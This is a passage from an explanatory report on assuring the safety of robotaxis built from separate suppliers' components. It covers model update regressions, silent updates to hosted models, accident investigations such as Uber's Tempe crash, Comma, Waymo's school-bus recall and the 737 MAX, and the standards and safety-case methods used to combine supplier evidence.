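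The causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The distance model's own test gave most weight to nearby objects, while most cars in the data were farther away. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new distances were probably better, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the better distance model produced the better detector, and the score rose from 30.5 to 34.2. The loss could therefore be repaired, but only by people who could examine both models' errors and change the detector's training data, and in the invented service those people would work for different companies.

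Srivastava and colleagues showed that a model's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some inputs collapses. They trained a character reader on a small, clean data set, then retrained it on a larger one in which they had swapped a quarter of the labels between easily confused characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0. Average accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89 to 10 per cent. Accuracy on capital Z fell from 79 to 21 per cent, although they had not changed its labels. For a fraud filter that looks for fake company names such as "Nlke", they estimated that the chance of a misreading rose from 55 to 86 per cent. Because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately, the size of the damage does not show how much harm ordinary updates do, but hurried human labellers do make this kind of mistake.

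### What the driving experiments of 2026 add

The captioning system and the character reader passed on text that people can read. When components exchange embeddings instead, an update can barely change a component's own score and still make the car drive much worse. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a perception model twice on the same data, with different random starting numbers. The two versions scored 0.593 and 0.586 out of 1 on a test of how well they mapped the car's surroundings. The researchers then swapped one version for the other without changing the learned driving policy. In a simulator, the driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100, and the car completed only 54 per cent of its route on average. The new embeddings carried similar information, but arranged in a way the policy had not been trained on. When the sensors changed as well,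 the driving score fell to 15.3.

Retraining everything downstream of perception restored the score in both cases, but took 22 hours in the case with new sensors. Stitching, which adds a small layer that translates the new embeddings into the old arrangement, brought the scores back to 98.5 and 91.2 and needed less than an hour of training in the harder case. An integrator with access to the embeddings may be able to fit such a layer itself, so control over this kind of update is not always dispersed. The driving tests covered only a right turn into dense traffic, with a policy especially sensitive to changes in its input. Even with its average score restored, the car may not succeed in the same cases as before.

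Updates to the driving software also raise the question of whether the developer's test measures driving at all. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated two learned planners, the components that choose a car's path, with recordings of real traffic. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive a simulated car, so each error affects what happens next.

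For one of the planners, 6 of the 12 final versions scored better than the original in the open-loop test, but all 12 scored worse in the closed-loop test. A company that relied on the open-loop error would have approved six updates that drove worse in simulation, although some of the losses were small enough to be due to chance. Across the 12 runs, 146 scenarios went from pass to fail and 56 went from fail to pass. None of the 24 main runs across both planners measurably improved on the original in closed-loop driving.

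These results come from research planners and one training recipe, and the main test used only 64 scenarios, too few to detect small gains. Companies with more data and more careful tuning presumably do better. For an integrator, the important finding is that two reasonable tests can disagree about whether the same update is an improvement.

### Training a new model to keep the old one's successes

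A supplier can try to prevent flips while it trains the new model. The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

training loss = ordinary error + weight × difference between the two models' outputs

The weight is 1 for images the old model got wrong and 6 for images it got right, so training moves the new model closer to the old one mainly on the images the old one got right. Setting the weight for wrong answers to zero worked much less well, apparently because the new model needs examples of all the old model's behaviour to reproduce the useful part. Raising the weight for right answers to 21 increased both errors and flips.

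The loss in accuracy depends on how much the update was going to improve the model. The table gives Yan and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Update | Error, ordinary training | Flips, ordinary training | Error, focal distillation | Flips, focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.3% | 6.4% | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Larger network | 25.9% | 4.9% | 26.5% | 2.9% |
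| Larger network and more images | 23.8% | 3.6% | 27.9% | 2.4% |

Retraining the same network sacrifices almost no accuracy. In the last row, the supplier avoids flips on about 1 per cent of images but accepts about 4 per cent more errors overall. A new model can hardly improve on an old one while training keeps its outputs close to the old one's. For a robotaxi, that trade makes sense only if familiar errors are much less dangerous than new ones, which depends on precautions the supplier may know nothing about.

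A simpler method gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right, without comparing outputs. The evidence on it is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues found that it improved both accuracy and compatibility on small images with some wrong labels, though it didn't fully repair the mislabelled categories. Yan and colleagues found that it reduced flips only slightly on ImageNet and increased them from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent on a collection of wildlife photographs.

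Averaging the outputs of many networks works better. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks in both the old and new versions, which cut flips to 1.7 per cent and also lowered the error rate. But the car would have to run all 16 networks on every picture, which is hard to do within a 0.3-second limit.

Most of these methods fail when an update adds categories. When Yan and colleagues expanded a model from 500 categories to 1,000, flips on the original categories reached 8.1 per cent, and focal distillation reduced them only to about 7 per cent. Part of the increase was unavoidable, because the new model had twice as many labels to choose from. A perception company that adds scooters and delivery robots to its model's categories faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

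All these methods also require the old model, which an integrator loses when it changes supplier. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines this situation in document search, where an independently trained search model replaces the existing one without retraining for compatibility.

The integrator could instead keep both versions and use the old one for risky cases. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using releases of small language models from four families. All the updates raised average accuracy, but on one set of programming tasks, each of the five main updates failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that could identify the riskiest tenth of cases, so that the old model could handle them. No sign worked for every update, and the fallback brought a clear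 net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three examples they highlight.

On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted flips fairly well when the researchers knew that the old model was right, but not much better than chance when they didn't. A car on the road has no correct answers to check against, so it can't tell which of two disagreeing models to trust.

### Announced, silent and hosted updates

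Everything so far assumes that the integrator knows about each update, but a supplier may also make a silent update, which is one it doesn't announce. If the component reaches the integrator as a file, the integrator can detect a silent update by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. The integrator can't do this if the component is hosted, meaning it runs on the supplier's computers and the car or its operator receives only the answers. Perception has to run in the car because braking can't wait for a network connection, but a robotaxi service might use a hosted model to update its maps or to help remote staff interpret a blocked road.

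| Update | Can the integrator detect it? | Can it test the new version first? | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, delivered as a file | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the supplier supports the old version |
| Silent, delivered as a file | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Yes, once it notices | Yes, once it notices |
| Announced, hosted | Yes | Only if the supplier offers both versions for a time | Only until the supplier withdraws the old version |
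| Silent, hosted | Only from changes in the answers | No | Only by leaving the service |

Even when a supplier announces an updated file, it may not list the flips, so the integrator has to find them with its own test cases. How much the integrator must retest, and whether it should release the update to a few cars first, depends on how much of the earlier evidence still holds.

The evidence on unannounced updates to models that suppliers host comes from language models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites reports from March 2023 that developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's service noticed changes in its coding style and in how it followed instructions, though no update had been announced. According to the paper, detecting such changes takes between a day and several weeks. Alarms that count errors miss them because the service still answers every request. The customer has to track properties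 of the answers, such as their length and similarity to earlier ones.

Providers often let customers choose a named version of a model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that they may still change the software or hardware that runs it, or alter the model itself to block misuse. The paper proposes a cheap test in which the customer regularly sends a single token, roughly a short word, and records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies. The test can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities it needs. A positive result also shows only that something changed, so the customer still has to find out whether the change matters.

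*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for AI agents built on hosted models. When the provider releases a new version, the user suspends the agent, discards and rebuilds the record of normal behaviour that its monitor uses, and restarts the agent only after it passes validation again. Without a new record, the monitor would compare the new model's behaviour with the old model's and either raise false alarms or miss real problems. The rule can't help with a silent update until someone notices it. It would also be expensive for a robotaxi service, because suspending a component that every car needs means parking all 1,000 cars.

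## What have accidents and recalls shown?

The best evidence on whether divided knowledge and control have hurt anyone comes from investigators and regulators who had to establish, after real harm or a near miss, who knew what and who could have acted. Experiments can show only that such division could make a system dangerous. Four cases cover very different arrangements: a test car that Uber built on a Volvo, an add-on device that owners fit themselves, a robotaxi fleet almost entirely under Waymo's control, and an airliner whose flight-control software contained no machine learning. Investigators have finished their work on the test car and the airliner, but the US inquiries into the add-on device and the robotaxis are still open.

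### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system. The fullest account is the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

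Uber had the knowledge it needed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers said they routinely met people crossing this way. The company trained the drivers for such encounters with motorised dummies. Yet its engineers had designed software that did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Volvo knew what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking could do about such a pedestrian.

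Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, an arrangement that Volvo had made possible. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brake module wasn't designed to choose between two sets of braking commands. With Volvo's systems off, only Uber's software and the test driver could brake for a hazard. A second employee had also ridden in the car until about five months before the crash, when Uber merged the two jobs.

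Uber had also limited its own software's braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If an emergency required more than these limits allowed, the system waited one second without telling the driver. After that second, if braking within the limits still could not prevent a crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

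The table sets what Uber's system did beside what Volvo's would have done, according to a simulation that Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | No action |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | No action |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Changes to "bicycle", first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Warns the driver |
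| 1.5 to 1.4 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer round her | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", recognises the emergency and begins its one-second wait | Continues braking |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Continues braking |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

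The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. Volvo simulated the crash with those systems on, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber's software could not have matched that, since a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 miles an hour when it reached her, even if the software had skipped the one-second wait and braked as hard as its limits allowed.

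Both companies had to take part in the repair. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and engineers from the two firms agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. When testing resumed that December, Volvo's protection stayed on. The repair required no scientific advance, so the companies could probably have made it before they put the cars on public roads.

Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, sorted the investigators' findings by role. They listed 11 findings as definite contributions to the death and attributed six to Uber, three to regulators or lawmakers, and one each to the driver and the pedestrian. They attributed none to Volvo, although it had enabled Uber to switch off the braking. They also drew a bow-tie diagram, a standard safety method that shows the barriers before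 and after a dangerous event. The diagram left out the regulators because engineers do not usually draw barriers that nobody built. An analyst using only that method would have missed some of the parties who could have prevented the death.

It is uncertain whether Volvo's braking would have saved her. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The braking system also worked for pedestrians only up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when braking would have begun. An independent track test was more reassuring. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed sharply before hitting it. Still, the case is weaker evidence against divided ownership than it first appears. Uber alone made the software that discarded the woman's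 earlier positions and chose how to supervise its drivers, and a company that built the entire car could have made the same mistakes.

### Comma's add-on driving device

Comma, a small American company, sells a $999 device with cameras and a computer that owners mount on the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. Its software, openpilot, helps with steering and sometimes with speed. The driver must supervise it constantly, so a car with the device is not fully autonomous, but the car's parts come from even more parties than a robotaxi's. The device works with over 350 models from 27 carmakers, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*.

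Knowledge of the finished system is split among several parties. Comma understands openpilot, and each carmaker understands its own brakes and cruise control. Because openpilot is open source, outside developers also publish modified versions, known as forks. The owner connects the parts at home, which Comma estimates takes about 15 minutes, and so becomes the integrator, like the survey firm that changed its drone. Three generations of the device and 350 car models could make about 1,000 combinations, not counting forks. A hobbyist who modifies the software is unlikely to own more than one or two of those cars.

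In some car models, openpilot controls both steering and speed, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). In others it only keeps the car in its lane, and the carmaker's adaptive cruise control still does the braking. Two cars with the same device on the windscreen may therefore rely on different companies' software to stop for a parked lorry.

On 21 September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates vehicle defects, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 Comma devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes the five crashes that prompted it. In each crash, a car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five caused 11 other injuries.

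One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota RAV4 hit a police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the car was running a fork called FrogPilot, and Comma said in its crash report that the device appeared to be running third-party software.

So far, NHTSA has confirmed that the device was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. It has not found a defect. It plans to examine the system's performance and the safeguards meant to keep its use safe, as Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports.

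The inquiry first has to establish which software was steering and which was braking in each crash, because a device can be switched on without controlling anything. The cause could be Comma's original code, a change in a fork, the carmaker's cruise control, or a mismatch between them. The driver's attention also matters. Comma warned on its website that stationary vehicles could affect openpilot's performance and that the software limits how hard it brakes, while promising "hands free driving for the car you already have" in its advertising.

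The five crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the 30,000 devices have travelled. The weakness is not limited to add-on devices. As IT之家 points out, driver-assistance systems have long had trouble with stopped vehicles, and Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations over systems sold in their own cars.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo is the best available test of whether divided ownership explains these failures. It develops the driving software, runs the fleet, installs the updates and employs remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations. Jaguar built the vehicles in the recall, but Waymo's software controls whether they stop for a school bus. If the failures happened mainly because knowledge and control were split between companies, Waymo should be able to find and fix such a fault.

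Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had passed buses showing these signals. The company finished updating the affected cars to fix the problem on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed a recall on 10 December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 Jaguars.

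The incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA, which is also investigating Comma, opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. It will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which it says are a majority of all those identified in its earlier investigation.

The update may have helped even though a majority of the incidents came after it. If it halved the rate of violations and the cars then drove three times as far as before, there would be 150 later incidents for every 100 earlier ones, so 60 per cent would come after the update. The count does show that the update did not eliminate the problem, which is enough for the comparison with divided companies.

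The cause is still unknown. Wilson reports that in at least one violation, a remote worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus. Waymo says it has received no citations for school-bus violations since March 2026, which may mean that later changes worked. But somebody has to notice a violation and pursue it before Waymo is cited, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of how many school buses the cars met and how many of those they passed. Waymo has refused requests to keep its cars away from schools while children are arriving and leaving.

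One possible explanation is that Waymo, like any maker of a learned component, has no complete specification to test an update against, so its tests could miss the next difficult scene, such as a stop arm half hidden by a tree while the traffic around the car starts to move. Waymo employed the remote worker and operated the car, but that did not prevent the two from understanding the scene differently, which is the kind of mismatch Leveson describes.

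Ownership may still make a difference. Waymo could update the whole recalled fleet without asking another company, whereas Comma cannot do this for owners who run a fork of its software. Nobody knows how long a service with five suppliers would have taken to send out the same repair, or whether it would have worked any better.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control function behind two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, contained no machine learning, and engineers could read every rule in it. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

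Boeing knew more about MCAS than anyone else, but few people at the company understood all of it. During development, Boeing extended MCAS from fast flight to slow flight and raised the largest single movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Before the first crash, the manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not explain MCAS. Boeing had also meant every aircraft to alert the crew when the two angle sensors disagreed, but a supplier mistakenly delivered software that enabled the alert only where the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and put off the correction until an update planned for 2020, according to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020).

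Pilots could overrule MCAS with switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, if they worked out in time what was happening. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, could withhold approval, but it had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that an outside workshop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting the power to the motor. They did not record everything that had happened, so the next crew took off without the full account. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again reacted to a false reading, and 157 people died.

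The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the regulator had certified the software. It found that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Separate groups within the regulator had received information about it in pieces, so staff found it hard to recognise what the whole function could do. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, and had not adequately tested that assumption against the many alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

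Both accident investigations have ended, although American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. The case shows that readable rules are not enough when nobody understands how the parts work together, even if one company designed the function, but it is not evidence about learned components. Readable rules did help a great deal with the repair. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Regulators could read those limits, calculate their effect and test them in flight before they let the aircraft return to service in late 2020. If Waymo's trouble with school buses lies in a trained model, NHTSA has no comparable rule to inspect.

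### Integrated and divided companies compared

| Case | Who controlled the parts involved | What failed to reach the people who needed it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber, with Volvo for the factory braking | Test drivers' experience of people crossing away from crosswalks | Final |
| Comma | Comma, fork developers, carmakers and owners | Not established | Open |
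| Waymo | Waymo, almost entirely | Not established | Open |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, with suppliers and a repair workshop | The full behaviour of MCAS | Final, with a dispute about one crew's actions |

Divided ownership cannot be the whole cause, because the violations at Waymo continued after an update that one company wrote, tested and installed. The two finished investigations, into Uber and Boeing, also support this. Uber employed both its test drivers and its software designers, and Boeing employed both the engineers who extended MCAS and those who wrote its safety assessments. In both cases, as at Shell's Moerdijk plant, the knowledge failed to spread within one company.

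Ownership still matters when a fault lies in how two companies' parts work together. After the Tempe crash, Uber could correct its own software, which had been discarding earlier positions, but it needed Volvo's help to make the car's brakes handle two sets of commands. Both repairs were ready when testing resumed nine months after the crash, so the case does not show that the joint repair took longer. But the division between their systems did give the companies a technical reason to switch off a working protection, and Uber accepted that reason too easily.

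Four cases can't show how much ownership matters on average. This section includes them because people died or a regulator intervened, and because officials published what they learned. Divided systems that worked well for years don't produce accident reports. If three quarters of all systems came from several companies, so would three quarters of the systems in accidents, even if ownership made no difference. A fair comparison would need faults per mile for integrated and divided fleets on similar roads, and nobody has published such a comparison.

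Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missed warning look more obvious than it was. It is easier now than it was in 2017 to say that Uber's engineers struck the wrong balance between false alarms and missed hazards. They had a real problem with false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for shadows can also cause accidents.

The open inquiries could still change the comparison. If NHTSA traces most of Waymo's later incidents to remote staff, the case will be more relevant to how people and software share decisions than to learned components. If it traces them to the driving software, Waymo will be the clearest example so far of a company that controlled nearly all of its system and still could not tell whether a repair had worked.

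## Can evidence from separate suppliers be combined into one safety case?

An integrator has to argue that a robotaxi is safe before anyone is hurt, using whatever its suppliers agree to share, whereas an accident investigator can demand documents from every company involved. In the invented service, the perception company sends test results, the carmaker sends brake measurements and the fleet company sends a cleaning schedule. All three may be accurate, but the integrator still has to show that the parts make a safe car together, which requires knowing what each company assumed.

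Carmakers have combined suppliers' evidence for decades. This works well for a part such as a brake, because its maker can state what it will do and the buyer can check that it does. Both steps are harder with a learned component.

### How carmakers divide the safety work

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for hazards that come from faults in a car's electronics and software. A customer and a supplier working under it sign a development interface agreement, which divides the safety work between them. According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, the agreement names a safety manager on each side, lists each company's tasks and the documents they will exchange, and sets safety targets. The targets include an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part. The chapter on shared development in ISO (2018) also covers choosing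 a supplier and an agreement for production, operation, service and decommissioning.

The companies decide for themselves who does what. A presentation from Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian industry group, points out that the rules mainly concern process, and that a customer could even leave the hazard analysis to a supplier. It also warns that sharing the work may mean disclosing confidential information. In practice, a supplier discloses what the agreement lists, so an integrator that forgets to ask where the perception model performs badly has no claim under the agreement to that information later.

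Under a compromise from the German carmakers' association VDA for similar agreements on cybersecurity, the supplier delivers a summary of its security case and the customer reads the full version on the supplier's premises. The perception company could show its list of weaknesses in the same way, without handing over a copy. But this would help only if the integrator's engineers knew what to look for.

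Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that this lets a supplier reuse one design across several vehicles and speeds up certification. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the future car and designs the part to fit those assumptions. The part comes with a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines this manual as a description of the limits on the part's use and the work needed to integrate it.

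A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as a camera model that fails to recognise a pedestrian under an umbrella. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how a supplier can also develop a part out of context under this standard. The supplier documents its assumptions, the part's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and the carmaker checks the assumptions against the whole vehicle. The perception company would therefore have to disclose its model's weaknesses and their triggers, which is the information it has most reason to keep secret.

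### Contracts and modular safety cases

In an assumption and guarantee contract, a supplier promises that its component will meet guarantee G if assumption A holds. The carmaker's brake promise has this form, since it holds only on a dry road and for braking requests of up to 6 metres per second squared. To combine such contracts, the integrator has to show that the other companies' guarantees and the operational design domain together satisfy every assumption. The driving software can guarantee the limit on requests, but no component can guarantee a dry road, so either the service stops when it rains or the carmaker has to make a second promise for wet roads.

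Contracts can also depend on each other circularly. Suppose the perception company promises timely reports only below 30 miles an hour, and the integrator promises to stay below that speed only if the reports arrive on time. The car could then go too fast and the reports arrive late without either company breaking its contract. The usual solution is to order the promises in time, so that the car's speed at any moment depends only on reports that have already arrived, and to start the car from rest.

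For a learned component, A has to describe the scenes in which the promise holds, but the semantic gap makes that description incomplete. The promise is also usually a percentage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Burton and others that applies contracts to learned components despite these limits, so that engineers can test the parts of a system separately.

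In a modular safety case, each supplier writes the argument for its own component, including the claims that others may rely on and the assumptions behind them. The integrator then argues that the modules fit together. In their safety case templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call this step a side claim, a justification for why several smaller claims are enough to support a larger one. The templates also have engineers write down reasons for doubting each claim, called defeaters, and then answer them. An integrator can do this only for problems it can imagine. For example, it would not think to doubt its braking threshold unless it knew that its test images came from the perception model's training set.

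| Arrangement | What the supplier discloses | What it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Development interface agreement | The documents the two companies listed | Everything else |
| Safety element out of context | Assumptions, limits on use, integration work; under ISO 21448, also known weaknesses | Internal design |
| Assumption and guarantee contract | Conditions and promised behaviour | How it achieves the behaviour, and often the evidence |
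| Modular safety case | Claims, assumptions, and the argument and evidence or a summary of them | Training data and design files, if the buyer accepts a summary |

### Where the York method needs another company's knowledge

The most detailed public method for arguing that a learned component is safe is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York. Paterson and colleagues describe its six stages, each of which produces documents and a piece of the safety case. The table shows who would hold the necessary material in the invented service.

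| Stage | What the engineers need | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards, system design, operating conditions | Integrator, carmaker, fleet company |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the car, turned into measurable ones for the model | Integrator and perception company together |
| 3. Data | Training, test and verification data, with a log of how people made them | Perception company and its data vendor |
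| 4. Training | A log of design decisions, and internal test results | Perception company |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used | Perception company or, preferably, integrator |
| 6. Deployment | Details of the car's computer and sensors, integration tests, plans for monitoring | Carmaker, integrator, fleet company |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that recognises stop signs. The model must detect a sign in 95 per cent of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 per cent of pictures. A perception company could not work out these numbers alone, because they depend on the car's top speed and worst-case braking, how many stop signs it meets in 1,000 miles, and how many detections the driving software requires before it acts.

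The developers then replace the three requirements with a minimum of 0.90 on a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. A model could miss more signs, raise fewer false alarms and keep the same score. Somebody therefore has to show that a model above 0.90 also meets the original requirements, which requires knowledge of both the car and the score.

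The data stage raises a similar problem. The example uses images from German roads, taken with a different camera, for a car that will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that British roads do not have and argue that the two cameras are comparable, a claim that only someone with details of both cameras can judge. They also start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, because they believe the scenes are similar enough. If another company built the truck, the developers may not be able to get the records of that training.

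In the verification stage, the engineers add artificial fog to the images until the score falls below 0.90. The result is useful only if someone knows how thick the fog gets on the car's routes. In the invented service, the fleet company knows this. At deployment, the engineers have to repeat the tests on the car's computer, which is less precise.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alarm. In the sepsis project, doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together just to define an unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues also describe a prostate cancer tool that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its designers had not identified this hazard, which emerged when hospitals used the tool. These cases suggest that AMLAS requires the right evidence,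 but they are less informative about whether five companies with separate commercial interests would supply it.

### What suppliers should write down

Under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, the developers of a learned component must tell the developers of the larger system if the component does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for some inputs (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). This would help a great deal in combining evidence from separate suppliers. The component's developers also produce a definition of the inputs it must handle, its safety requirements and a list of its known weaknesses, and they must look for gaps in the data that could make the component unsafe.

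Hawkins illustrates the specification with the same stop-sign detector and also helped develop AMLAS, so the two documents are not independent support for each other. The example does not cover a supplier that would rather not disclose its weaknesses. Companies would presumably have to settle that in the development interface agreement.

*DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), a guideline from a joint group of General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, says that suppliers of learned components follow no common rules, which makes it difficult for carmakers to check and accept their products. It asks suppliers to describe the sensors and inputs the model expects, where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned the data, and how the model performs on the computer that will run it. It also asks for examples likely to fool the model, such as banners with pictures of people. A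 supplier that will not share its full data set should provide samples and statistics. The carmaker must explain what the component is for and which vehicle functions depend on it.

The guideline was deliberately kept light because the field was young, and much of it uses "may" where a contract would use "must". The information it calls for is still more useful than the usual summary of test scores. For example, statistics broken down by weather and time of day would let the integrator see whether a 99 per cent detection rate came mostly from sunny afternoons.

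The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from seven other countries, recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's training data sources and known limitations. The list is meant for security, but it could also help reveal a hidden interaction. If the perception company and the firm that sold the integrator its test scenes named the same image vendor, the integrator would have a reason to check for overlap between the training and test images before setting its braking threshold.

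### How small doubts add up

Suppose the integrator's safety case rests on ten statements. Four are claims that the perception model, the driving software, the brakes and the fleet company's maintenance each do what their owners promise. The other six are assumptions about how these components fit together.

| Interface assumption | Who relies on it | Who can keep it true |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras sit where the training images assumed | Perception company | Carmaker |
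| The lenses are clean enough | Perception company | Fleet company |
| Reported positions carry accurate time stamps | Integrator | Perception company |
| Confidence scores keep their meaning | Integrator | Perception company |
| Braking requests stay within the agreed limit | Carmaker | Integrator |
| The tyres grip as well as they did in the brake tests | Carmaker | Fleet company |

Suppose also that the integrator is 99 per cent confident in each of the ten, and that the car is safe enough if all ten are true. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

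chance that at least one statement is false ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10

With 99 per cent confidence in each of the ten statements, the integrator can be sure of only 90 per cent confidence that all ten are true, however the doubts are related. If the doubts were independent, the figure would be only slightly higher, at 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. It would reach 99 per cent only if the statements were sure to be all true or all false together. To guarantee 99 per cent confidence in all ten, the integrator would need 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

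The sum also leaves out the side claim that these ten statements are enough. If the integrator is only 95 per cent sure that no eleventh is needed, the guarantee falls to 85 per cent. Few engineers could justify claiming 99.9 rather than 99 per cent confidence in a lens-cleaning schedule, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic. The arithmetic is more useful as a warning that a safety case combining ten good reports is weaker than the individual reports.

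Ninety per cent confidence in a safety case means being 90 per cent sure that its claim about the failure rate is true. It does not mean that one trip in ten will end in a crash. Suppose the safety case concludes that the cars will have at most one serious crash per 100 million miles. At that limit, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have 0.5 crashes a year. Now suppose that if any of the ten statements is false, the real rate is one per million miles, or 50 crashes a year. The expected number is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5.5 a year. That is about 11 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that a statement is false.

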